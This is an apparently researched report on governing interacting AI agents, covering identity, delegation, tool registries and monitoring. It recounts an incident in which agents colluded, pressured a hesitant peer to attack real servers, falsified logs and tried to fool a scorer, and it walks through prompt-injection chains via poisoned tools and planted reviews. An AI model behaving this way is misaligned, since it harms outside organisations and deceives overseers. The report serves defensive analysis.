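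Someone who puts model alignment first can accept the facts of the intrusion and still deny that it shows a separate problem with groups. One developer ran all the agents, and about 95% of those in the attack used a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI identifies four kinds of misalignment that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. The first two can occur in an agent working alone, and the agents that attacked real systems in the Anthropic and UK incidents had no group encouraging them.

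Even the communication may have come from training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others, and it believes that this behaviour generalised to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. Severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident in a post on Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested in a comment that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communication and concealment were useful ways to do so. If that is right, OpenAI needs to repair its training, and a better model would not have posted on the message board.

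The conditions were also unusual, since few companies start tens of thousands of agents at once, let some of them run for days, give many of them impossible tasks and turn off the safeguards. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, so agents in most deployments may have had little opportunity to fail in this way.

That last point is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI had not connected these agents either. They came into contact because they used the same internal service. A count of deliberately designed multi-agent systems leaves out agents that meet through a shared service, codebase or website. OpenAI also maintains that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This may well be true, but those guardrails are outside the model, so the argument supports system-level governance as much as it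 supports better alignment.

The group also seems to have changed what individual agents did. OpenAI lists the adoption of goals from other agents as one of the causes, and this cannot happen to an agent alone. In one case, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Agents could also restrain one another. One agent gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask a researcher for a dataset. It asked the message board for consent, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent appears to have complied. The group enforced a rule against such emails while it was also breaking into a company's servers. The model's training may explain why such a rule appealed to the agents, but the decision depended on a procedure the group had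 developed.

METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This seems hard to dispute in one case. An agent shuts down after it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer treats that answer, but some agents left behind scripts that reported the scorer's activity to the board, where others could use the information. For the other milestones, METR says it would need further experiments to know how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. The agents did not achieve their main goal of fooling the scorer during the period METR studied.

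Better models would reduce some of these risks. A model that accepts failure on an impossible task has no reason to collude with other agents, and one that is harder to persuade will do better in a debate with an adversary. Better models help less with correlated failure. If a better model halves the failure rate in the invented example, there are still 5,000 failures on the bad day. And if the model is so good that competitors adopt it too, their agents will fail on the same day.

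Market division is even harder to prevent by changing the model, because a firm's agent may not see enough of the market to recognise the pattern, and an agent that always suspected collusion would be a poor manager. For failures of this kind, the claim that good agents can do harm together seems well founded in principle. The intrusion supports the claim less strongly, because the agents involved were not good ones.

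### Evidence that would distinguish the two explanations

The most direct test would be to give agents running on the same model the same tasks, tools and safeguards, but let only some of them communicate. Researchers would also have to match the total computing budget, since a group can pool its members' resources and a single agent with a larger budget might do the same things. If lone agents attacked outside systems as often as connected ones, the fault would lie in the model. A much higher rate in the connected groups would show that interaction matters.

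The records of the intrusion can't settle whether the message board made agents behave worse. The agents that found it were mostly stuck on impossible tasks, and agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to find it. Even without the board, they might have behaved worse than the thousands of agents that did not find it. Only random assignment would remove this bias from the comparison.

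Another test would place well-aligned agents under bad incentives. Researchers could take a model that kept to its authorised targets in its developer's tests, such as GPT-6 Astra. They could then have many copies of it run competing firms or share a scarce resource, and reward each copy only for its own results. If the copies kept prices competitive and shared the resource sensibly, the case for better models would be much stronger. If they divided the market while passing every individual test, improving the kind of alignment that developers now measure would not be enough.

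Törnberg proposes a third comparison, in which matched populations of the same agents work under different rules, to test whether changing the rules alone can change what a group does. A positive result would show that deployers can do something useful by changing the rules before the next model arrives. It would not prove that the original failure came from the group, since good rules might also restrain badly aligned models.

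## What no single organisation can see or stop

During the July intrusion, Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its servers but could not switch them off. OpenAI, which was running them, could have done so at any time but did not yet know that they were responsible. If no single organisation can see or stop a whole system of agents, this separation of knowledge and control will become more common as companies let their agents deal with other organisations' agents. How much control a company loses depends on where it deploys its agents.

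### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agents | One organisation | Several organisations under shared rules | Anyone |
| Who can see them | That organisation | Each sees its own, and a shared operator may see what passes between them | Each sees its own |
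| Who can stop them | That organisation | Each stops its own, and the operator can suspend a participant | Each stops its own |
| What trust rests on | Knowing where every agent came from | An agreement, or a platform that vouches for participants | Claims an agent can verify, or nothing |
| New failures | Misread handoffs, spreading errors, false agreement | Conflicting incentives, collusion, deals nobody authorised | Fake identities, poisoned shared tools, captured infrastructure |

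An organisation moves to a different governance tier when it connects its agents to something new, regardless of how capable the model is. This can happen without anyone noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built to talk to people is no longer under singular governance once a customer uses their own agent to contact it, and the company cannot force that agent to identify itself.

Suppose a company uses agents to buy server hardware, and at first they only prepare orders. One agent collects requests from staff and passes them to a purchasing agent, which drafts an order for an employee to place. A request for "two more like the last ones" reaches the purchasing agent without the name of the office that sent it, so the draft lists the wrong model. The company holds both agents' logs, so it can trace the error to the missing name and replace the free-text message with a form that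 has a field for it. Mistakes of this kind are common. Reid and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which found that about a third of failures came from miscoordination between agents.

Next, the company lets its purchasing agent negotiate with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. In an example from Reid and colleagues, the agent starts with permission to spend $20,000, and the negotiation lasts several days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can still read its agent's logs and switch it off, but it can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The supplier may already have shipped the servers. The company made the original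 error and could have prevented the deal by making its agent check the limit again before committing, but only the marketplace could have given every buyer a cooling-off period.

Some failures in this tier are visible only to the marketplace. Suppose each supplier's agent learns that rivals match its price cuts, so it stops making them. As when firms divide a market, someone would have to compare all the suppliers to see the pattern, and the suppliers have little reason to look because they profit from it. Simpler software has already had a similar effect. According to Reid and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that margins at German petrol stations with one or two local rivals rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

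Shared rules can also let organisations see together what none of them could see alone. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. But most of the evidence for this tier still involves agents on one side only. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart.

Finally, suppose the company lets the purchasing agent look for products on the open internet. The agent finds a product-comparison tool in a public registry and connects to it. The tool ranks one manufacturer's servers too highly and keeps a copy of the company's budget. The company can't inspect software on somebody else's server or remove the tool from the registry. If it notices that something is wrong, it can disconnect its own agent, but other buyers will go on using the tool.

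Agents in open environments also struggle to tell an incompetent counterparty from a hostile one. In *WOLF* (Agarwal et al., 2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games. The game is roughly balanced when competent humans play it. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

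### One bad update in a public tool registry

Reid and colleagues use an invented case to show how a failure can spread between companies that have no relationship with each other. Many agents connect to a popular volunteer-run server that offers tools such as a market data feed and a translation service. An attacker contributes a routine-looking update to one of the tools, or breaks into the server. The tool still returns the expected data, but its responses now also contain instructions, for example to send a copy of the agent's context to a certain address.

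Some agents follow the instructions. Others summarise the server's response for a colleague's agent or a partner company's agent, and the summary includes the instructions. Within hours, agents in dozens of organisations are following them. The server's operator does not know which agents use it, and each affected company sees only a small anomaly, such as an unexpected call to an outside service.

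Several parties can each provide part of the remedy. The tool's publisher can sign each release cryptographically so that agents can check where it came from. Signing exposes releases from an impostor, but if the maintainers mistakenly accept an attacker's update, they will sign that too. A signature on the software also does not cover what a hijacked server sends back.

The registry's operator can vet tools before listing them and revoke bad ones. But vetting covers only the version it examined, and revocation helps only if agents check for it. The same tool may be available elsewhere. Stein found most servers on GitHub and others on Smithery, a registry about ten times the size of the official MCP one. No operator can stop a bad tool from spreading across all of these places, and Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

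Companies that run agents can treat everything a tool returns as untrusted. They can strip out anything that looks like an instruction, or first pass the response through a separate agent that has no permission to act. This is probably the most valuable remedy, because a company can apply it without waiting for others. It won't catch a false exchange rate, though, since a wrong number contains no instruction to remove.

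Nobody appears to have observed the whole sequence, but parts of it are well documented. *MCP Guardian* (2025) describes how malicious servers can hide harmful code behind useful functions, and notes that security for community-run servers was underdeveloped at the time. Wang and colleagues found in *MCPTox* (2025) that poisoned tool descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. Riegler and Gautam (2026) counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though these did not necessarily succeed. The closest real case may be the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

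Most use of public tools may be safer than the number of unknown publishers suggests. In Stein's data, registered companies published only about 5% of tools, but their servers accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Those companies can be identified and have reputations to protect. But an attacker who compromised one of their popular servers would reach far more agents than through an obscure one.

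AI increasingly helps to write these tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Across all servers, the figure was 28%. Reid and colleagues infer that other agents, rather than human operators, increasingly add tools to the registries. The data don't establish this, because Stein counted a server if its repository contained even one trace of AI help, such as a configuration file for a coding agent. A person may still have designed, checked and published the tool. The method also misses AI help that left no trace.

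A more modest worry is that the same coding assistant helped write so many of the tools. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with signs of AI help, so a recurring mistake in its code could appear in thousands of servers. Stein also points out that agents may start to build their own tools as needed without publishing them. Outsiders would then have fewer public tools to inspect, even as agents used more tools overall.

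### Fake identities and captured infrastructure

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Suppose the purchasing agent checks a seller's reputation before placing an order and finds three customers who report successful deals, but the seller registered all three identities. The attack works because the reputation system counts identities and new ones cost almost nothing. A seller that cheats can also return under a new name. The usual defence is an identity system that ties every agent to a verified owner, so that praise from the seller's own agents doesn't count.

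Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook as early evidence of fabricated identities. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security firm Wiz traced the platform's more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 each. Owning many agents is not an attack, so this mainly shows how easily one person can create many identities. An agent created fake identities during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which is better evidence of an attempt to deceive.

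That agent was also trying to corrupt software that other people might depend on. Infrastructure capture goes further. It occurs when a few agents gain so much influence over shared infrastructure that their advantage sustains itself. For example, a highly rated agent may attract more customers, who give it more ratings, and these may keep it ahead of better newcomers.

Money could have the same effect. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found in experiments that more capable agents got significantly better outcomes when negotiating with other agents. Agents might then spend their profits on more computing power, which would make them more capable still. The rest of this loop is speculation, and Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed capture at scale. The examples so far are harmless. Agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage,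 have built a GitHub page where other agents can contact them and have listed themselves in public directories of agents.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

The importance of these risks depends on whether agents will interact far more than they do now. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect that they will. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could perform any task that people routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI may appear first in a network of more limited agents, which pass each task to whichever agent is best placed to do it. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system from one developer.

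The hypothesis depends on agents having complementary skills, so that together they can do more than any one of them. Specialised agents must also remain cheaper than a frontier model for many tasks. Shared protocols such as MCP must let agents find one another and exchange work, and connecting them must cost little, or the network will stay sparse.

The protocols already exist, and it seems plausible that specialists will stay cheaper. It is more doubtful that agents will have complementary skills. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of a financial report, one agent coordinates the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. These agents differ mostly in their tools, and a single agent could have them all. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that individual models are limited, since most can't complete software tasks longer than about three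 hours. That figure is out of date, and there is less reason to combine agents as individual models become more capable.

Even if the hypothesis is wrong, agents could still deal with one another much more often. Companies trade because they hold different goods, data and licences, and their agents would have the same reasons to deal with each other even if they all ran on one model. For example, a supplier's agent has information about the supplier's stock that a buyer's agent could not work out for itself, however intelligent it was.

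If a patchwork AGI emerged, it might be hard to recognise, because no developer would have the whole system in its laboratory to test and general capability might increase gradually. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. They propose having agents trade in controlled sandbox economies. That advantage depends on somebody controlling the place where the agents meet, and nobody controls an open environment.

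### Staying in closed settings

A company can avoid many of these problems by keeping its agents away from strangers, or by letting them do very little when they meet one. An agent that only answers questions from a fixed handbook, and has no tools that could do serious harm, is fairly safe even if the customer is a hostile agent. It is also less useful, but many companies accept that. The customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 were mostly of this kind.

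This protects the company that makes the choice but does little for anybody else. Hugging Face never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI thought it was running a closed test. Shoppers can pay inflated prices without using an agent. Restraint can even put a company at a disadvantage. If several companies' agents draw on the same limited resource, such as a free data service, a company that restricts its own agents leaves more for the others, and the service may still collapse. Reid and colleagues conclude that such limits need to come from the shared rules.

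### Model providers as gatekeepers

Many agents run on models from a few companies, so those companies might see what nobody else can. In the registry case, a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI could notice the same planted instruction reaching hundreds of its customers, even if each customer saw it only once. It could then block that text for all of them, perhaps before any registry revoked the tool. This seriously challenges the claim that no single organisation can see or stop the whole, and it would not require a new institution.

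A provider sees only what goes into and comes out of its own models. It may not know what a tool did with a request, or whether a customer authorised a purchase. Some patterns would also be hard to look for without invading customers' privacy. For example, to find out whether suppliers' agents had stopped competing, a provider would have to compare confidential data from rival companies, which few of them would welcome. When Anthropic studied its customers' tool calls, it could examine only individual calls, but an attack may involve several.

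Attackers can also avoid a provider's monitoring by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are about four months behind the frontier, so attackers only have to accept a slightly weaker model. This matters less for the victims of a poisoned tool, who have no reason to hide from their provider. Gatekeeping by providers is therefore likely to protect careless customers better than it stops determined attackers.

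Providers also have a financial interest in keeping customers, who pay to use their models and can go to a competitor if cut off. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control, and it probably has no incentive to monitor them either. Even a provider with good reason to look can miss something, as OpenAI did in July.

A provider that finds a poisoned tool can protect its own customers within minutes, but agents running on other providers' models will keep calling it until somebody tells those providers and the registry.

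## Identity and permission: who an agent is and what it may do

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used working credentials that one of them had found on the public internet. Such credentials work for anyone with a copy, so a successful login does not show who is connecting or on whose behalf. For decades, companies have designed access controls for people and conventional software. Each agent needs its own identity, and services need a way to decide what it may do.

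### What an agent's identity refers to

Identification gives an agent a name that distinguishes it from people and other agents. Authentication checks that whoever presents the name is entitled to it, usually by requiring proof that only the holder of a secret cryptographic key could produce. Authorisation determines whether the agent may take a particular action. Delegation passes some of one party's authority to another and records on whose behalf the second party acts. A system can get some of these right and others wrong. For example, a hotel might be certain which company's agent is making a booking and still not know whether the traveller agreed to the price.

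It is less obvious what an agent's name should refer to. Naming the model helps when someone discovers a flaw in it, but millions of sessions may share it. Naming the running instance lets an investigator tell one agent from its copies and stop only that one, though the instance may exist for only a few minutes. The deployer lasts longer and can be held responsible for harm, but it may run thousands of agents. Naming the task provides the best basis for permissions but does not identify who is responsible.

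The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to claims that others can verify. Such a credential can name the instance and carry signed statements about its model, deployer and task. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) also attaches IDs to instances, such as a single chat session.

### Borrowed logins and the confused deputy

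The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it a person's password. According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this has quickly become common. Sharing a password makes the agent's actions look like the person's, so nobody can later prove which of them made a payment or opened a medical record. The agent can also reach everything the person can. Running an agent under the user's account on a laptop causes the same problems.

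Developers often give agents a long-lived API key, a string of characters that lets any program that presents it use a service. NIST warns that these keys do not prove identity and often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that every agent have its own identity. If an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose an engineer may read salary records and change servers, while her agent may read code and change servers. When the agent works for her, it can change servers but can't read salary records, and the log shows both names. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole company has no single user, so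 Thakker would let it run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels.

Separate identities make the records clearer, but they don't stop an outsider from tricking an agent into misusing its permissions. Security engineers call a program tricked this way a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler with permission to write to a protected directory. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file in that directory gave its name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

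Prompt injection makes LLM agents especially prone to this. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) mentions a case, disclosed by the security group Unit 42, in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine response.

Some companies keep credentials from their agents by using a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential to each outgoing request. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it. But Thakker points out that if the proxy adds the credential to any request the agent makes, the proxy itself becomes a confused deputy. The proxy therefore needs a list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent.

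### A delegation chain, step by step

Suppose a user lets an LLM agent book a weekend trip and spend up to $500. The agent finds a hotel and starts a sub-agent to make the payment. It authorizes the sub-agent to spend up to $300 of that budget, only at that hotel and only within the next ten minutes. A payment service separate from both agents keeps a signed record of each authorization.

| | Travel agent | Payment sub-agent |
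|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The user | The travel agent, acting for the user |
| Spending limit | $500 | $300, which counts towards the $500 |
| Permitted merchants | Any travel company | One hotel |
| Expiry | Sunday at midnight | Ten minutes after issue |

An attacker has written in a guest review on the hotel's page that every booking requires a $250 deposit to another company. Four minutes after receiving its grant, the sub-agent acts on this claim and asks the payment service to send the money.

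The payment service first confirms that the signatures on both grants are valid. The sub-agent proves that it holds the right key. The grant has six minutes left, and $250 is within the limit. But the merchant is not the hotel, so the service refuses the payment. A spending limit alone would have let it through. The check works no matter how persuasive the review is, because the service only compares the two merchants' identifiers and never reads the review.

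The service then logs the time, the user, both agents, the amount, the requested merchant and the reason for refusal. The service should write this log itself, since agents in the July intrusion falsified records of their own commands. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga similarly advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. The payment log won't show why the sub-agent made the request, so an investigator also needs the harness's record of what the agent read.

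Suppose the user sees the refusal and cancels the travel agent's grant. The sub-agent's authority came from that grant, so it should end too. If the payment service checks the status of the whole chain before each payment, the cancellation takes effect at once. If it checks only the expiry time in the sub-agent's credential, the sub-agent can keep paying the hotel for up to six more minutes. Cancelling the grant doesn't recover money already paid in either case.

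Short expiry times limit the damage when nobody remembers to revoke access. Kolhe cites the Salesloft Drift breach, in which access tokens stayed active for months after the work they served had ended. The breach compromised more than 700 organisations.

Sub-agents can exceed a budget even if each grant is smaller than the one it came from. If the travel agent started three payment sub-agents with $300 each, every grant would be below $500, but the sub-agents could spend $900 in total. The payment service therefore has to keep one running total for the user's whole budget. This is harder if the sub-agents pay through different services, because then no single service has a record of all the spending.

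Even with a correct total, the planted review could have led the travel agent to buy a worthless $300 upgrade at the same hotel, and this would have passed every check. It could also have misled the agent earlier, when any travel company was still allowed. The limits cap what the user can lose, but they don't ensure that the agent spends the money well.

### What OAuth and SPIFFE contribute

Much of this chain can use existing standards. OAuth lets one program use another on a person's behalf without that person's password. When a user connects a calendar to an agent, for example, the calendar provider asks the user to agree, then issues the agent a token that permits certain actions, such as reading entries. The provider can later cancel the token without changing the user's password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,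 2026) describes OAuth as the main way that the Model Context Protocol authorises agents' access to tools.

SPIFFE gives identities to running programs. As Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* explains, a program presents evidence about its environment, such as its code and the platform it runs on. A separate service checks this evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, so the developer doesn't need to store a permanent secret in the program.

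Neither standard is enough for the hotel payment. A basic OAuth token often has broad permissions, and a thief can use it as easily as its owner. SPIFFE can show which program is running, but not whose trip it is booking or whether the model has just read a planted instruction, since the program's code stays the same. Engineers have written extensions and related standards that fill some of the gaps.

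| Standard | Use in the hotel payment |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Shows that the request comes from the payment sub-agent |
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives the sub-agent access without the user's password |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | Makes a stolen token useless without the matching key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Specifies the hotel and the $300 limit |
| Transaction Tokens, still in development | Carry the limits down the chain from the user to the sub-agent |

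These standards help only where services adopt them. An OpenID Foundation (2026) group studying threats to agents notes that users and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing.

Agents that operate a browser can bypass these controls, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) points out. OAuth limits what a program can request through a service's API. If an agent clicks through the hotel's website while the user is logged in, the website may treat it as the user. No token then specifies a merchant or a limit, so the card or the browser has to make any such check.

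### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began to address these problems in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such work. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

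On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Harold Booth and three co-authors. The tenets have roughly four purposes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The first is accountability, which requires each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The second is to keep access minimal, temporary and revocable, and to involve a person when the stakes are higher. The third is to separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. The fourth is to record each agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter and that reveals any tampering.

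According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. All four contribute to the refusal in the hotel example. The delegation record shows what the sub-agent may spend and for whom, and least privilege limits it to one hotel. Because the policy is outside the model, a planted review can't change it. The sub-agent also can't get a different answer by asking again more persuasively, since the decision is deterministic.

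NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments on a rolling basis. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

The gap is probably widest for consumer agents. NIST notes that a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it apart from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST's concept paper left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST's project has since expanded to include consumer uses, but its methods are easiest to apply where one organisation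 runs both the agents and the systems they use.

Involving a person when the stakes are higher is also difficult. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim approves one. An agent can also ask for the user's password as part of a request for help, then use it to impersonate the user. One remedy is to have the user approve a plan in advance, such as a hotel and a price limit, so that the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from the plan. SpruceID, a digital identity company, adds that such a request should include enough context for the person to judge it without reconstructing the whole task.

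### Agent IDs and registries

People who deal with an unfamiliar agent may need information about it as well as proof of its identity. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose IDs that others can use to look up information about an agent, such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compare this to aviation, where an ID identifies a particular aircraft and leads to information about others of the same type. They think IDs are most warranted for agents that can have a large effect, such as those that make payments or contact people.

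A registry lets people look up this information. The hotel in the example could use one to find the travel agent's deployer, make a complaint, and check whether anyone had revoked the agent's ID. Companies or governments could run registries, and a bill by US Senator Mark Warner provides for a federal one. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces of infrastructure that other controls depend on.

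### Credentials for payments

Payment companies already issue credentials much like the sub-agent's grant. In September 2025, Stripe introduced shared payment tokens, which it and OpenAI used for purchases inside ChatGPT. A token lets an agent start a payment without seeing the card number, and works only for a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. In the same month, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign "mandates" that record what they asked an agent to buy or which final basket they approved. In a dispute, a bank can compare these records with what the agent bought.

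Legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules that predate the technology, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer who spoke at the conference that Biometric Update covered. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised the problem that an agent can present a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) without anyone having verified its specific intent. iProov has a commercial interest in stricter checks, but the hotel example supports Forrest's point, because the sub-agent made a wrong payment even though its identity was genuine.

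### What an ID cannot prove

In TechRadar's *Why 'never trust, always verify'*, an executive of Cato Networks argues that a verified login shows that a system recognises an agent, but not that the agent's next action is safe. An ID may do harm if people treat it as a mark of quality. It is like a car's number plate, which helps the police find the owner after an accident but doesn't show whether the brakes work.

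Finding an agent's owner is still useful. After Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents, OpenAI took another week to connect them to the attack, and an ID on their traffic might have saved that time. However, agents that break in with stolen credentials are unlikely to identify themselves. OpenAI could have labelled the traffic at the edge of its own network, but it thought it was running a closed test and had little reason to.

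Registries have a similar weakness, since they cover only the agents that owners choose to register. A criminal running an open-weight model will not register it. An owner whose agent has a bad record may also discard the agent's identity and register a new one, which makes sanctions harder to enforce.

Services can respond by requiring identification for risky actions. A bank might let any agent read its interest rates but require an ID before a transfer. Unregistered agents can't do much harm there, so the bank doesn't need every agent in the world to register. If websites demanded IDs for everything, people and small developers without accepted credentials would lose access to much of the web. But South and colleagues argue that the open web also needs robust authentication of agents to protect it from being locked down. Websites that can't tell good agents from bad ones may block them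 all.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

Traceable agents can expose the people who use them. If an agent presents the same ID to a pharmacy, a trade union and an insurer, those organisations could combine their records and learn that one person is behind all three visits. Agents may also make far more visits than a person would, so the combined record would be more detailed.

One solution is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. Another is selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. The issuer combines each fact with a different random number, turns the result into a scrambled code called a hash, and signs the list of hashes. To show a hotel that its user is over 18, the agent reveals that fact and the random number used with it. The hotel recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. The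 hotel learns that the issuer vouches for the user being over 18, but doesn't learn the user's name or address.

The signed list can itself identify the user if two services compare their copies. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of credentials and have the agent use each one only once. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can go further and prove a statement about a credential without showing it.

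These methods conflict with accountability if nobody can find the owner after a fraud. As a compromise, the issuer can keep the owner's name and disclose it only under a court order. The hotel then learns very little, but the issuer holds a list of everyone who uses an agent, which would be valuable to a thief or an intrusive government. If services check with the issuer that a credential is still valid each time an agent presents it, the issuer may also learn which services each agent uses.

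Issuers would have commercial power as well. They could charge high fees, refuse applicants or favour their own agents. If many marketplaces relied on one issuer, a mistaken revocation could shut a business out of all of them.

Having several issuers would help, since a business refused by one could go to another. Websites can already choose among many certificate authorities to vouch for their identity, and browsers accept certificates from any authority on a trusted list. But the system is only as secure as its weakest authority. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other websites. Browser makers, who controlled the trusted list, stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. For agents, the power to exclude an issuer would probably belong to the large marketplaces and payment networks that decide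 which issuers to accept.

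## Monitoring agents in use

An agent with a genuine identity and a sensible spending limit can still buy the wrong thing. Monitoring helps the people responsible for the agent discover such mistakes. It involves recording what agents do, detecting actions that may be harmful, reviewing them, and intervening when something is wrong. A failure at any of these steps can let harm continue. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, one of Meta's internal agents exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

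Recording what agents do is probably the easiest part of monitoring them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to follow than human agents. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

### What each layer can record

Suppose an online shop's refund agent pays a customer the same $90 refund twice. Evidence of the mistake may appear in six places.

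| Layer | What it can record | Who usually holds the record | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs, written reasoning and internal activity | The model's provider, though the shop can keep the text | The model requested the refund again after an error |
| Harness | Tool calls, results and approvals | The shop, or a vendor that hosts the agent | Two calls to the payment tool, the first of which timed out |
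| Host | Programs started and files changed on the machine | The shop, its vendor or a cloud provider | Nothing unusual |
| Network | The time, size and destination of each connection | Whoever runs the network | Two connections to the payment company |
| Identity | Logins, tokens and permissions | Whoever runs the login system | The agent used its own valid token both times |
| Receiving system | The change that took effect | The payment company | Two refunds of $90 |

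The payment company's record shows that the customer received $180. The harness's record helps explain why. The first refund had gone through, but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent tried again.

Few organisations hold all six records. If a vendor hosts the agent, the shop may have only the logs from its own login system and databases. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive advises such companies to use those logs to learn what each agent normally does, and to set alerts for anything different.

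Opinions differ on which layers most need attention. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test agents. The Mitiga executive objects that the monitoring advice in these practices covers the first four layers but omits identity, the layer through which a deployed agent acts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried more about the model, because monitoring networks, machines and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour. These concerns are compatible, because the outer layers mostly show what an agent did and the inner ones help to explain it.

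A model's written reasoning is one of the best available clues to why an agent acted, but it does not always match what the model does. Penalising models for what monitors find there may also teach them to hide it.

### Records the agent cannot alter

As with the hotel payment, the receiving system's log is better evidence than the agent's own account, because the agent can't alter the log. The account can be wrong even if the agent falsifies nothing. For example, if the refund agent never learns that the first payment succeeded, it will report a single refund.

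The shop should also send its own logs to a system that the agent can't change with its credentials. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarises the guidance on logging that CISA published in August 2026. The guidance treats logging systems as critical to security, because an attacker who compromises them can prevent detection and corrupt evidence. It also treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not an authoritative record, so a company that uses a model to summarise its logs should keep the originals.

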